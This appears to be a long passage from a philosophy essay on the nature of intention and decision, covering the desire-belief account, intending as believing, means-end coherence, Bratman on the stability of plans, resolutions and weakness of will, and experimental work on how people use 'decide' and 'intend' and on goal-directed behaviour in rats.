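Kieran Setiya raised two other objections to the desire-belief account, and Sinhababu answers both. The first is about people's knowledge of their own actions. Setiya holds that people who are doing something intentionally believe that they are doing it, or at least are more confident of it than they would otherwise be. (If not, they are doing it by doing other things of which this is true.) He thinks this is necessarily true, but having a desire and a means-end belief doesn't guarantee it. Setiya objects that if people had to infer what they are doing from what they intend, they might fail to make the inference.

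Sinhababu replies that desires prevent this failure by directing people's attention to what they are doing. Suppose he is writing a paper while kicking the wall in time to music. He knows that he is writing because his desire to write the paper directs his attention to it. But he has no desire that would make him attend to the kicking, so he may not know he is doing it until a colleague thumps on the other side of the wall.

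This explains why people usually know what they are doing, but it doesn't imply that they must. Sinhababu argues that they don't have to, using the example of Bridget, a girl who often bounces in her chair without intending to. An evil wizard has kidnapped her and falsely told her that if she ever intends to bounce, a spell will hold her still and make her think she is bouncing. She is 99% sure that this is true. The wizard then summons a demon that eats anyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget wants to survive and can't keep her bouncing unintentional, so she starts to bounce on purpose, while thinking there is only a 1% chance that she is bouncing.

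Setiya had anticipated cases like this. He thought we should compare the person's confidence with what it would be if their automatic behaviour had been shut down, and Bridget is more confident that she is bouncing than she would be if she were sitting still. Sinhababu answers that people don't ordinarily use "otherwise" this way. Tolvanen sides with Setiya, because Bridget's unintentional bouncing has already stopped by the time she bounces on purpose. But it stopped only because she formed the intention, so it seems fair to ask how confident she would have been without it. The case is bizarre, but a single possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what is necessary.

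### Choosing one's reasons

Setiya's second objection is that people choose the reasons for which they act. He might write a book for personal satisfaction, for a fragment of immortality, or out of ambition, and he thinks he can choose which of these is his reason. People can't acquire or lose desires and beliefs just by choosing to, so if his reasons are desires and beliefs, it is hard to see how he could choose among them.

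Sinhababu replies that people can want one of their desires, rather than another, to move them. Someone who notices that he is about to write to gain immortality, and strongly wants not to write for that reason, may hold back until his desire for satisfaction moves him by itself. This takes a good deal of self-knowledge. People who hate sexism, for example, may still make sexist decisions because they don't realise what is influencing them. The favoured desire must also be strong enough to produce the action.

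In one of Sinhababu's cases, a King has proposed to a poor young woman. He is rich and very kind, but also old and grey, and she would have turned him down if he had been a commoner. She would love to marry him for his kindness alone. She regards it as a good reason and knows her own mind perfectly, but she can't make it her only reason, because his kindness wouldn't have been enough to make her accept. The case is persuasive evidence against the claim that people can act on any reason they accept. Sinhababu also observes that people rarely try to choose their reasons, and that they cook or cross the street without caring which desire is moving them.

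It is less clear that his explanation works when people succeed. Suppose Setiya's desire for satisfaction is strong enough to get him to write. His desire for immortality still favours writing too. Wanting not to write for the sake of immortality could stop him from writing at all, but it isn't obvious how it could let him write while keeping the desire for immortality from contributing.

### Is forming an intention a kind of reasoning?

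King doubts that Sinhababu has properly explained how forming an intention differs from practical reasoning in general. According to Sinhababu, when people reason about means, a desire and a belief produce a new desire, but when they form an intention, reasoning only joins an existing desire to a belief. King finds this strange, because forming an intention looks like a special case of practical reasoning. If it were, one would expect the intention to be the new desire to take the means, but Sinhababu is trying to explain the intention to achieve the end.

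In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Sinhababu says that desires and beliefs combine in the same way in both cases, much as phrases do. "See you" is a phrase, and it remains one within the longer phrase "see you in the future". Likewise, a desire to eat remains a desire when it combines with a belief about how to get food, and the combination is a desire for the means. So when he writes that reasoning creates a desire for the means, he is agreeing with Smith that this desire consists of the original desire and belief. He has no deeper psychological explanation of why they combine this way and treats it as a basic law, much as organic chemists rely on the fact that carbon forms four bonds and leave physics to explain it.

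This clarifies what Sinhababu means by combining, but it doesn't help with case B. Maya has two combinations of desire and belief before she decides, one for the bus and one for the train, and she still has both afterwards. If deciding makes a difference, it must change which of them would move her to act. King's question about reasoning therefore leads back to Maya at the corner on Saturday, and to whether her being settled on the bus is anything more than the bus combination currently having the greater force.

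### Intending as believing

Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that an intention is a belief, based on practical reasoning, that one will do something. A student might say "I'm going to fail this exam" because she hasn't studied enough, or because she has decided to fail in order to impress someone. She expresses a belief in both cases, but on their view only the second is an intention, since she holds it because failing seems worthwhile, not because she has evidence that she will fail.

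They support this partly by considering how people answer questions about their own future. If a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he thinks about whether he would enjoy it and how much it would cost. He doesn't normally estimate how likely he is to go. They argue that he can answer a question about what *will* happen this way because deciding to go just is coming to believe that he will. People also use the same words, such as "I will go to Peter's party", to express an intention and a belief.

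Their third argument concerns planning. Suppose Petra intends to spend part of February in Paris. She will plan to see friends there and not in New York, which makes sense if she believes she will be there. If she merely wants to be in Paris, however much, it isn't irrational to make no such plans. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that other theories can explain all this, and claim only that theirs does so most simply. They also object that in Sinhababu's account, any commitment comes from the beliefs, not the desire. This seems partly right, since he relies on beliefs to explain exclusion. Their view also fits the example of Maya's Friday better than his does. A poster of train seats needn't affect her belief that she will take the bus, so she can still intend to take it.

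One objection is that people can intend to do things that they doubt they will do. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home but know that he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bicycle. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that such intentions have unstated conditions. He intends to stop provided that he doesn't forget, and he believes that he will stop in that case. Likewise, they say that a basketball player taking a free throw intends to score provided that he doesn't shoot wrongly. This saves the theory, but the player's belief that he will score if he doesn't shoot wrongly is close to trivial. His intention seems to be about getting the ball into the basket, and not just about what will happen if nothing goes wrong.

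Marušić and Schwenkler also have to distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra believes that her flight will contribute to global warming, but she doesn't intend to contribute to it. They answer that she bases this belief on evidence about flying, but bases her belief that she will fly on seeing flying as a good way to get to Paris.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Grice thought that if deciding meant forming a belief, it would be "licensed wishful thinking", because people would be forming beliefs without enough evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that when something is up to an agent, the agent settles whether it will happen by forming a belief with the aim of *making* it true, which the evidence can't do. This is more convincing for Daniel, who can easily get to the wedding, than for Susie, who has good evidence that she will give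 in to Robert. Marušić and Schwenkler would say that she can treat this evidence as a reason to strengthen her resolve or avoid the temptation, and not only as a reason to change her prediction. But if she does neither, her belief that she will leave him looks a lot like wishful thinking.

Sinhababu can accept that intentions are beliefs in some possible minds. He claims only that a suitably related desire and belief are enough for an intention, and that *human* intentions consist of them. He allows that people could build artificial intelligences with separate states of intending, as Bratman describes, and he can imagine angels whose intentions consist of a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing. An imaginary creature like Bridget is enough to refute Setiya's claim about what is necessary, but refuting Sinhababu would require evidence about actual people.

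## What does a decision demand of an agent that a desire does not?

Philosophers who disagree about what intentions consist of mostly agree that intending something exposes people to criticism that wanting it doesn't. It is fine for Maya to want to take both the bus and the train, but irrational for her to *intend* to take both, as with Bratman's basketball game and unfinished paper. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, call this kind of fault structural, because it lies in how a person's attitudes fit together. We can spot it without knowing whether any of the attitudes is sensible. Two friends who disagree about whether Maya should visit at all can agree that she shouldn't intend to take both.

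Bratman's version of the demand is that all of a person's plans, taken together, be consistent with each other and with what the person believes. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, add that intentions combine. If Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and also intends to ski at Chamonix, it makes little sense to say that she doesn't intend to ski at both. Goldstein had earlier suggested an exception. Suppose Ana intends to visit each of fifteen resorts but knows from past winters that she will run out of money and energy. Then perhaps she doesn't intend to visit all fifteen. She also violates Bratman's demand, since she believes she won't carry out all these plans, yet it isn't obvious that she is irrational.

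Holton thinks the demand is weaker for what he calls partial intentions. A man finds a tree across his driveway and plans to try a crowbar, then a chainsaw, then his car, and to pay for an expensive removal service only if all of these fail. Holton says the man partially intends to move the tree in each of these ways. Ginet replies that the man has one ordinary intention with several conditional steps, which are consistent. Ginet's description seems better because it covers the case without a second kind of intention.

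Desires face some demands of this kind too. If Maya preferred the bus to the train, the train to a lift from a neighbour, and the lift to the bus, most philosophers would find fault with her preferences. But the fault is in how she ranks the options, and she can still want all three.

### Taking the means or giving up the end

Suppose that Maya has decided on the bus and then learns that she has to book by six on Friday. At five to six, she still intends to catch the bus but doesn't intend to book. She is now violating means-end coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* states the fault carefully. A person is incoherent if, at one and the same time:

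1. she intends to do E,
2. she believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M, and
3. she doesn't now intend to do M.

The second condition needs this careful wording. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there needn't intend to fly, because he may prefer to go by sea. A dentist who knows that she can't pull a tooth without causing pain has to intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does. A new doctoral student who knows that she will one day have to submit some final paperwork needn't intend to do so yet, if she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. Joseph Raz concluded that people may rarely be in a position to be incoherent in this way, but Maya is in one just before six on Friday.

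She can become coherent again by intending to book, by giving up her plan to take the bus, or by ceasing to believe that she needs to book. On this reading, the demand has "wide scope": it forbids having the intention and the belief without intending to book, but it doesn't specify which of these to change. Under a "narrow-scope" demand, if she has the intention and the belief, she must intend the means. The problem with the narrow reading is clearest when the end is terrible. A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, he ought to intend the killing, which seems wrong when he could give up power instead.

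The wide reading has its own problem, because it treats the three ways out of incoherence alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls this symmetry. Suppose Maya can't be bothered to book and, for that reason alone, persuades herself that the driver lets everyone on. This makes her coherent again, but it is hardly reasonable. Defenders of the wide reading reply, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain, that separate rules govern which attitudes people may base on which others. This seems right, but it means coherence is only part of what makes a change of mind rational.

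Means-end coherence can require people to intend means that they had no need to take. Suppose Maya could reasonably visit her sister or stay at home. Then she could also reasonably book a seat or not book one. If she intends to go but doesn't intend to book, we can't criticise her for either of these alone, only for the combination. She could have avoided this fault by never deciding to go.

### Must people want the means to what they want?

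Smith thought that people are under a parallel demand to want whatever they believe is necessary for something they want. Harcourt meant his man of sixty, who dreams of a World Cup final but has no desire to train, as a counterexample. Beddor and Goldstein cite two further apparent counterexamples from recent work on how we ascribe desires. In a case from Milo Phillips-Brown, Al wants to go to a concert but knows that getting there requires a long drive that will probably make him carsick. It sounds true to say that he doesn't want to take the drive. Elisabeth Villalta's example is a lecturer who wants to teach on Tuesdays and Thursdays next semester and believes that this will happen if and only if she works hard now. It doesn't seem to follow that she wants to work hard now.

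Smith could reply that "want" is ambiguous. Al doesn't want to drive on balance, but the concert may give him *some* desire to drive, and that is all the demand requires. I find this plausible, but it would make the demand weak, since Al could satisfy it with a faint desire that his dislike of being carsick always outweighs. If he *intends* to go to the concert and believes he must now intend to drive, a faint desire to drive isn't enough.

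Even the weak demand needs restricting. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a similar problem about belief. People aren't irrational for failing to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs, so some philosophers limit the demand to consequences a person is attending to or cares about. We could limit the demand on desire in the same way, so that it applies only when people notice the connection between the means and something they want.

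That helps with the number of means but not with how bad some of them are. John Broome pointed out that killing yourself is one way to get rid of pangs of hunger. He was asking whether a reason for an end is always a reason for the means, but the same question applies to desire. If a hungry man notices this and has no desire to kill himself, it is hard to see what is wrong with him. One reply is that he should have the desire, but one too weak to be worth mentioning. A better reply may be that the demand concerns only *necessary* means, as means-end coherence does.

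Chains of means cause a different problem. In Ryan Millsap's example, Kenny needs to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but it would use up the flour he needs for the cake. If wanting something as a means required Kenny to want the means to it, he would have to want to bake the giant loaf. So a demand on desire should presumably start from final desires and cover only means that would serve them.

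How we understand the demand also depends on what instrumental desires are. If they are separate states, rationality could require people to form them. If Smith is right that they aren't, it can require only that people connect what they want with what they believe, which the man with the cough fails to do.

Wanting and intending also differ in what follows from them. Nicholas would love a free trip on a private jet, but he doesn't want a trip on a private jet, since he would almost certainly have to pay for it. Beddor and Goldstein point out that if Nicholas intends to take a free trip on a private jet, perhaps because he has started pestering his rich friends, then he does intend to take a trip on a private jet.

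### Means and side effects

Carol intends to get drunk. She believes that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. She would be irrational not to intend to buy the alcohol, but she needn't intend the hangover. She is equally sure of both, so her confidence can't explain the difference. The difference between intending something and only foreseeing it also matters in ethics. Many people think that a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that nearby civilians will die, does something morally different from a terrorist who drops the same bomb in order to kill them.

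Beddor and Goldstein begin with a standard way of modelling attitudes. On this model, Carol intends whatever is true in every possible situation that fits her plans. If we include only situations that also fit her beliefs, she buys alcohol in all of them, so the model correctly implies that she intends to buy it. But she also has a hangover in all of them, so the model implies that she intends to have one. And if she believes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476, it implies that she intends this too. If we include situations that don't fit her beliefs, we avoid these results, but the model no longer guarantees that she intends to buy the alcohol.

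Their solution is to treat intentions as answers to a question about what to do, and to represent that question by the options a person is choosing between. Carol has four options, since she can buy alcohol or not and drink or not. She intends something only if it is true in every situation that fits her plans and it amounts to taking a particular option or any one of a group of options. Buying alcohol amounts to taking one of the two options that include buying. Having a hangover doesn't correspond to any option or group of options, so she doesn't intend it.

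Beddor and Goldstein then add a rule that if an action is part of someone's question, so is anything she believes to be a necessary means to it. They use this rule to argue for means-end coherence. Carol drinks in every situation that fits her plans. All these situations also fit her beliefs, and she believes she must buy alcohol to drink, so she buys it in all of them. Drinking is part of her question, so the rule makes buying part of it too. She therefore intends to buy. They give no similar rule for side effects, on the grounds that considering options takes effort. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get her drink, whereas thinking about whether to have a hangover doesn't.

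Beddor and Goldstein leave open whether the options divide up only the situations that Carol believes possible, but the theory needs the options to cover other situations too. Otherwise, if she believes that she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks, the theory would imply that she intends the hangover after all, because in every situation she believes possible, she has a hangover exactly when she drinks.

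A more thoughtful Carol might consider the hangover and decide to drink anyway. Beddor and Goldstein don't want to say that she intends the hangover just because she thought about it. They suggest that her question includes only acts she believes would help bring about what she wants on balance. This gives the right answer, but the answer now depends mostly on her desires and means-end beliefs. One could have said from the start that people intend what they do as a means and not what merely follows from it.

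The theory is also stricter than the careful version of means-end coherence. The theory requires anyone who intends an end to intend every means she believes is under her control and is certain is necessary. The new doctoral student would be irrational for not yet intending to submit her paperwork, which seems harsh. Beddor and Goldstein could avoid this by limiting their rule to means she has to settle on now.

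Their theory leaves open whether intentions consist of desires and beliefs. They show that defenders of the desire-belief account, people who think intentions are beliefs, and followers of Bratman could all adopt it.

### When is it reasonable not to think again?

Someone can be coherent at every moment and still be bad at carrying out her plans. Suppose Maya is planning a trip to her sister's. At noon she intends to take the bus, at one she switches to the train, and at two she switches back to the bus, adjusting all her other plans each time. Her intentions never conflict, so to explain what she is doing wrong we need a demand that applies over time. Kiesewetter and Worsnip say that philosophers argue a good deal about such demands, but that a ban on dropping intentions *arbitrarily* is among the less controversial.

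It is harder to say whether people should stick to an intention when they learn something new. Davidson wrote that an intention for the future is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given the person's current beliefs. This suggests that she has no reason to stick to the intention when those beliefs change. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that Davidson's comparison leaves out the drawbacks of reconsidering.

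Suppose that on Friday the railway announces an extra train that is slightly better than Maya's bus. Such news gives a person some reason to reconsider a decision, though perhaps not enough. Maya would have to reconsider if she learned that her bus was cancelled, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do, while a lower bus fare would only confirm her decision. In Bratman's own example, someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert learns on the way there that a string quartet is playing too.

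Suppose the train would satisfy Maya's desires better than the bus by 2 units, but she would lose 3 units by reconsidering, because she would have to find out how to get from the far station to her sister's house and rearrange lunch. If she reconsidered, she would switch to the train but end up worse off than if she had never thought about it. If the train were better by 10 units, reconsidering would leave her better off. If Maya only wanted to catch the bus, as in case A, and had made no arrangements around it, she would probably lose less by looking into the train.

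Maya usually can't work out these figures without doing much of the thinking she is trying to avoid. People therefore rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run, and he says that not reconsidering is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit. Suppose Maya ignores this timetable change because she generally does well by ignoring minor ones. If the train would have been better by 10, she has missed out, but she has still been reasonable. We couldn't call her reasonable if we looked only at what she gained and lost in this case.

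Stable habits also help people coordinate. If Maya's sister knows that Maya doesn't change her plans whenever a new train is announced, she will be more willing to drive out to meet the bus. Similarly, people can accept the early sacrifices of writing a book because they expect not to abandon it at the first excuse.

This theory resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and actions by the rules, and it faces a similar objection. J. J. C. Smart asked why someone who accepts a rule only because of its good consequences should follow it when she can see that breaking it would be better. He called following it in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman responds by restricting his theory. If it is obvious to Maya that reconsidering would be worth the time and effort, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider. Her habits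 determine whether she should reconsider only when this isn't obvious.

Edward McClennen defended an unrestricted view, on which people should stick to a policy that is beneficial overall even when breaking it would obviously be better, and so should drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. Bratman thinks that reflective people can't accept this, because they would have to justify their habits by their consequences while ignoring an overwhelming case, on the same grounds, for making an exception. He conjectures that the unrestricted view may still suit people who design artificial planners, since a designer can build in whichever strategy works best overall.

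Bratman's restriction depends heavily on what is obvious. Suppose Maya thinks the train is *probably* enough of an improvement to be worth the trouble, but it isn't obvious. Bratman lets her habit decide, so she may stick to the bus even though she thinks she is probably losing out. Smart could object to this too. Bratman might reply that people can't keep stopping to ask whether to reconsider. But Maya has already asked herself, so ignoring the answer no longer saves her that effort.

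### Can deciding create a reason?

A simpler explanation of why people should stick to their decisions might be that deciding to do something gives them a new reason to do it. If the bus and the train are equally good, Maya's decision could give her a reason to take one over the other. But if deciding always creates reasons, the ruler could give himself a reason to kill his rival just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem.

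Bratman tries to avoid this problem by saying that intentions provide only "framework reasons", which affect what people deliberate *about*. For example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost, and his intentions add no weight to either option. Framework reasons matter only because planning helps people get what they rationally want.

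Some examples suggest that intentions do more than this. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes one from Howard Sobel. Someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You can keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Before you form the intention, you have no reason to hand over the pencil, and doing so would be a slight bother. Yet it seems that a rational person could form the intention and get the nickel. Since rational people don't intend to do irrational things, forming the intention must have made handing over the pencil rational. Mintoff's own example is an offer of thirty dollars now if you mow his lawn for the ten weeks he is away.

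David Gauthier's explanation was that once you have made a commitment like the one to mow, you should consider only actions that are compatible with it, provided that you expect keeping it to leave you better off than if you had *never made it*. Suppose that ten weeks of mowing is as bad for you as losing twenty dollars. If you agree and then mow, you come out ten dollars ahead of where you would have been without agreeing, so mowing passes this test. It doesn't matter that you would come out thirty dollars ahead if you took the money and didn't mow.

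Under Gauthier's test, people have no reason to carry out a plan that leaves them worse off than if they had never adopted it, which rules out some cases of bootstrapping. But the test doesn't rule out the ruler's case if he would gain from killing his rival. Sobel was suspicious for a different reason, suggesting that a critic might call it "magic" for an intention alone to make an action rational. Bratman's restricted view is also less permissive than Gauthier's. On Bratman's view, if you have the money and your desires taken together obviously favour leaving the grass alone, you should reconsider.

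A defender of the desire-belief account seems to have an easier explanation. On Robert Audi's version, you intend to mow if you believe that you probably will and want to mow more than you want to do anything else. Forming the intention therefore includes coming to want to mow, and that desire gives you a reason. Mintoff doubts this explanation works, because he thinks such accounts of intention are mistaken. He argued this in "Buridan's Ass and Reducible Intentions" (2001). In his 2002 paper, he says only that they conflict with long-standing views about, for example, how preferences relate to judgements about what is preferable, and how reconsideration relates to new information.

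The lawn case is difficult for Audi because the offer shows you that it would be good to *agree* to mow, but doesn't make the mowing any more attractive. He would have to explain how accepting the offer makes you want to mow more than anything else. He could say that you want to keep your word, which is an ordinary desire. That is plausible for the lawn, but less so for the pencil, because the man with the nickel doesn't care whether you hand the pencil over.

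Mintoff also considers whether intentions make actions rational by removing the alternatives. Sobel describes a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove so that she won't answer the door, and suggests that someone could do something similar "all in her head". Mintoff objects that being unable to open the door isn't the same as intending not to. The handcuffed woman might be desperate to open it, and she couldn't change her mind. Another possibility is that intentions work indirectly, by engaging a desire to stick to one's decisions. Mintoff argues that various explanations of this kind fail too, and concludes that accounts like Gauthier's deserve a closer look.

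This is an argument by elimination, and it assumes that intentions make these actions rational. Sobel's critic could deny that. He could say that anyone who hands over the pencil after pocketing the nickel is making a very small mistake, which we don't notice because a nickel and a pencil hardly matter.

### Resolutions and temptation

In the examples so far, people have a reason to reconsider because they have learned something or have already been paid. Temptation can make people reconsider even when nothing like this has happened. Philosophers have traditionally described weakness of will as akrasia, which means intentionally acting against one's judgement about what is best. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes two people who think they should give up meat but still eat it. One has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steaks. The other cheerfully admits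 to being inconsistent and has never intended to stop. Both are akratic, but Holton thinks we would call only the first weak-willed.

He therefore defines weakness of will in terms of resolutions. A resolution is an intention that people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. People are weak-willed when they *unreasonably* revise a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to withstand. If someone intends to eat in one restaurant and a new desire leads her to another, she is at most fickle. Sometimes people ought to give in. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it is like, and is terribly thirsty after one, is being stubborn if he keeps going.

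Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A man who has resolved to work this evening may decide, when friends call, that going out would be better after all. He then acts on his judgement, so he isn't akratic, but he may well be weak-willed. Holton's definition handles this case better than the traditional one. But *What in the world is weakness of will?* argues that he went too far in claiming that the ordinary idea of weakness of will is only about revising resolutions too readily. The paper treats akrasia and weakness of will as distinct failings that typically go together, which would explain why people confuse them.

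Holton also thinks resolutions are hard to explain on the desire-belief account. Suppose you want to give up smoking soon but always want the next cigarette more than you want to resist it. You can smoke this one and still give up soon, so it seems you will never stop. A defender of the account could add a desire to be resolute, or a belief that you will give up if and only if you resist *this* cigarette. Holton replies that resisting feels like effort, not like one desire beating another, and that people exercising self-control show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse. He concludes that people have a separate capacity, willpower. The evidence for this seems weak, since effort might just be what acting on one strong desire against another feels like. Holton accepts that choosing between desires can also be a struggle, but says that struggle feels different.

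In his 2009 book, Holton describes a resolution as an intention together with a second intention not to abandon the first when temptation comes. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily as the first. If Maya can talk herself out of taking the bus, she can presumably also talk herself out of her intention to stick to that plan. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) makes a similar objection to accounts that add a desire instead of a second intention.

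Even if a resolution holds, keeping it may not be rational. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a puzzle in which the same action can appear rational given the person's beliefs and desires at the time, but irrational given the resolution. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, answers that a resolution gives people an extra reason to act, much as a promise does, and defends this view against the bootstrapping objection. Holton relies instead on a reasonable general habit of not reconsidering without new information.

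Ginet suggests that we can also tell when people should stick to a resolution by asking how they viewed the likely change of mind when they made the resolution. Suppose that on Thursday night Maya resolves to take the bus because she has overspent this month, and expects that the train's comfortable seats will tempt her. On Saturday, she sees the armchairs in the café window and begins to think that the train is worth the money. On Thursday she would have called this a mistake, so she was right to hope that she wouldn't reconsider. It would be different if the railway had cut its fare below the price of the bus. Maya resolved to take the bus in order to save money, so even on Thursday she would have wanted to switch if she had known about the cut.

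## What do experiments show about the two routes to action?

Philosophers mostly test their accounts of wanting and deciding against imagined cases, but researchers can check some of their claims. If deciding is forming an intention, as Mele thinks, nobody could decide to do something without at least briefly intending to do it. If ordinary speakers keep describing people as deciding without ever intending, either Mele's view is wrong or "decide" covers more than the momentary act he has in mind.

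### The chairman's emissions

*Deciding Without Intending* (Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that follow up a case McGuire published in 2016. The chairman of a company learns that a new programme will increase profits and also CO2 emissions. He wants the profits but not the emissions, because the company has a good environmental reputation. After thinking it over, he orders the programme to start, and profits and emissions both go up. McGuire found that people agreed more readily that the chairman *decided* to increase emissions than that he *intended* to. McGuire had put the two statements to different groups, whereas Nolte and colleagues put both to the same people. They then varied how people answered, and in the last experiment they used five different stories.

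| Experiment | People | How they answered | Decided | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 104 | Picking the better of two descriptions | 12% | 7% |
| 3 | 106 | Ticking every description that applied | 58% | 13% |
| 4 | 105 | Ticking, with "start the program" also on offer | 41% | 22% |
| 5 | 261 | Yes or no, about one of five stories | 73% | 48% |

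The gap almost vanished in Experiment 2. Participants had to say whether the chairman decided to start the programme and *knew* it would cause environmental damage, or decided to start it and *decided* to cause the damage. They made a similar choice about what he intended. Of the 104 participants, 91 denied both that he decided to cause the damage and that he intended to. Nolte and colleagues admit that this makes the first result look like an artefact, but point out that people may have thought both descriptions were true and one was better. The wording had also changed from increasing emissions to causing damage, and deciding to cause damage sounds harsher.

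The gap appeared again in Experiment 3, where people could tick as many descriptions as they liked. The results of Experiment 4 were less clear. A direct comparison still showed a difference, but it wasn't statistically significant in the full analysis, and most people denied that the chairman either decided or intended to increase emissions.

In one story from Experiment 5, Mike is driving to a work dinner with Maria. He takes the slower road to see the sunset, although he knows it will make them late. Of the 53 people who read this story, 45 said that he decided to arrive late and 26 said that he intended to. Nolte and colleagues conclude that people are "overwhelmingly inclined" to attribute deciding without intending. That conclusion is too strong, because only 79 of 261 people across the five stories attributed deciding without intending, while 112 attributed both.

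Even the clearest of these results is only weak evidence against Mele's view. It concerns what happens when people settle on a plan, and the chairman's plan was to start the programme. In Experiment 4, 98 of 105 people said that he decided to start it, and just as many said that he intended to. The extra emissions are a side effect that he foresaw, like Carol's hangover. People who say he decided to increase them may only mean that he made his decision knowing they would rise, and that he should be held responsible for the increase. Suppose Maya takes the bus even though she knows it will make her late for lunch. Her sister may complain that Maya decided to be late, but on Thursday night Maya settled only on taking the bus.

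A more serious threat would be a case where someone settles on an action as an end or a means, but people deny that she intends it. The experiments do give some reason to think that "decide to" and "intend to" aren't synonyms in everyday English. So philosophers who want to know what deciding is can't rely only on how people use the word.

### Rats, levers and the value of food

A rat can't tell experimenters whether it presses a lever because it wants to or out of habit, but they can find out what its pressing depends on. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues count an action as goal-directed only if the animal does it because it wants the outcome and believes that the action causes it. This is close to Davidson's pairing of a pro attitude with a belief. Experimenters can therefore test whether an action is goal-directed by changing how much the animal wants the outcome and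 seeing whether it acts differently.

*Investigating habits* describes an early test of this kind by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that they came to dislike the reward. When he gave them the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, so they couldn't stop simply because something nasty followed each press. To press less because they disliked the reward, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this reward and that the reward was now unpleasant. Animals with little training beyond learning the task did press less.

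The rats didn't always stop pressing altogether. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson as saying that he and his colleagues saw some "residual responding" that devaluing the food didn't affect, and suspected it was habit. The usual view is that actions start out goal-directed and become habits with practice. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them fill up on either ordinary chow or the food they had been working for. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less when they were full of the food the lever had delivered. The groups were small, but the result suggests that some pressing may be unaffected by the food's value even before it has had time to become a habit.

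Rodents, primates and some birds are also very sensitive to changes in how an action affects the probability of its outcome, according to Burton and Balleine (2022) in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. The product rule would predict this sensitivity, but the findings don't show that animals do the multiplication.

Surprisingly, a rat that knows a lever delivers food doesn't necessarily press it more as soon as it gets hungry. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for one of two foods that were new to them. He then deprived some of the rats of food and tested them all without any reward. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry. Likewise, rats that learned to press while hungry slow down when full only after they have eaten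 the food while full. Burton and Balleine call this instrumental incentive learning.

In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did more of the action that earned the solution, but only if they had first been allowed to drink it while thirsty.

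Balleine's hungry rats knew what the lever did, just as Nagel's thirsty man had to know what the vending machine does, but they still didn't press it more. They seem not to have known that this food is especially good when one is hungry. If so, the results fit the Humean picture well, because the rats had a need and a belief about the lever but didn't yet want the food more than before.

These experiments also bear on whether a want for a means can outlast its source, as the causal hypothesis seems to allow. Cox said that nobody had observed such a want. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after it is full may not be a counterexample, because it may have been pressing for the food itself rather than to relieve its hunger. If so, its want for the food remains until it discovers that the food is less enjoyable on a full stomach. It then presses less, without having to learn anything new about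 the lever.

So the rat's want for the means follows its want for the food quite closely. Smith's view predicts this, and the causal hypothesis is compatible with it. A defender of Smith's view can agree with Dickinson that the residual pressing is habit, so it need not favour the causal hypothesis.

None of this requires a rat to decide anything. Even when a rat has both a lever and a chain, the experimenters count how often it uses each, and it could divide its time between them without ever settling on one. So the experiments are evidence about case A, in which Maya comes to want the bus, but not about case B.

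According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, researchers have found it hard to adapt these tests to people. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston describes a relevant experiment by Watson and colleagues. People who have eaten a lot of one food usually prefer another, but participants were more likely to choose the first food anyway when they saw a cue they had learned to associate with it. The cue gave them no new information about the food, so it resembles the poster of train seats that briefly makes Maya want to take the train.

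### Does making a plan add anything to having a goal?

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish between wanting something and being settled on it, much as Bratman does. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer, in *Introduction*, describe the Rubicon model, which Heinz Heckhausen and Gollwitzer named after the river Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. In this model, people consider how desirable and feasible a goal is before they commit to it, and afterwards they turn to when, where and how to pursue it. Maya's planning narrows in the same way in case B.

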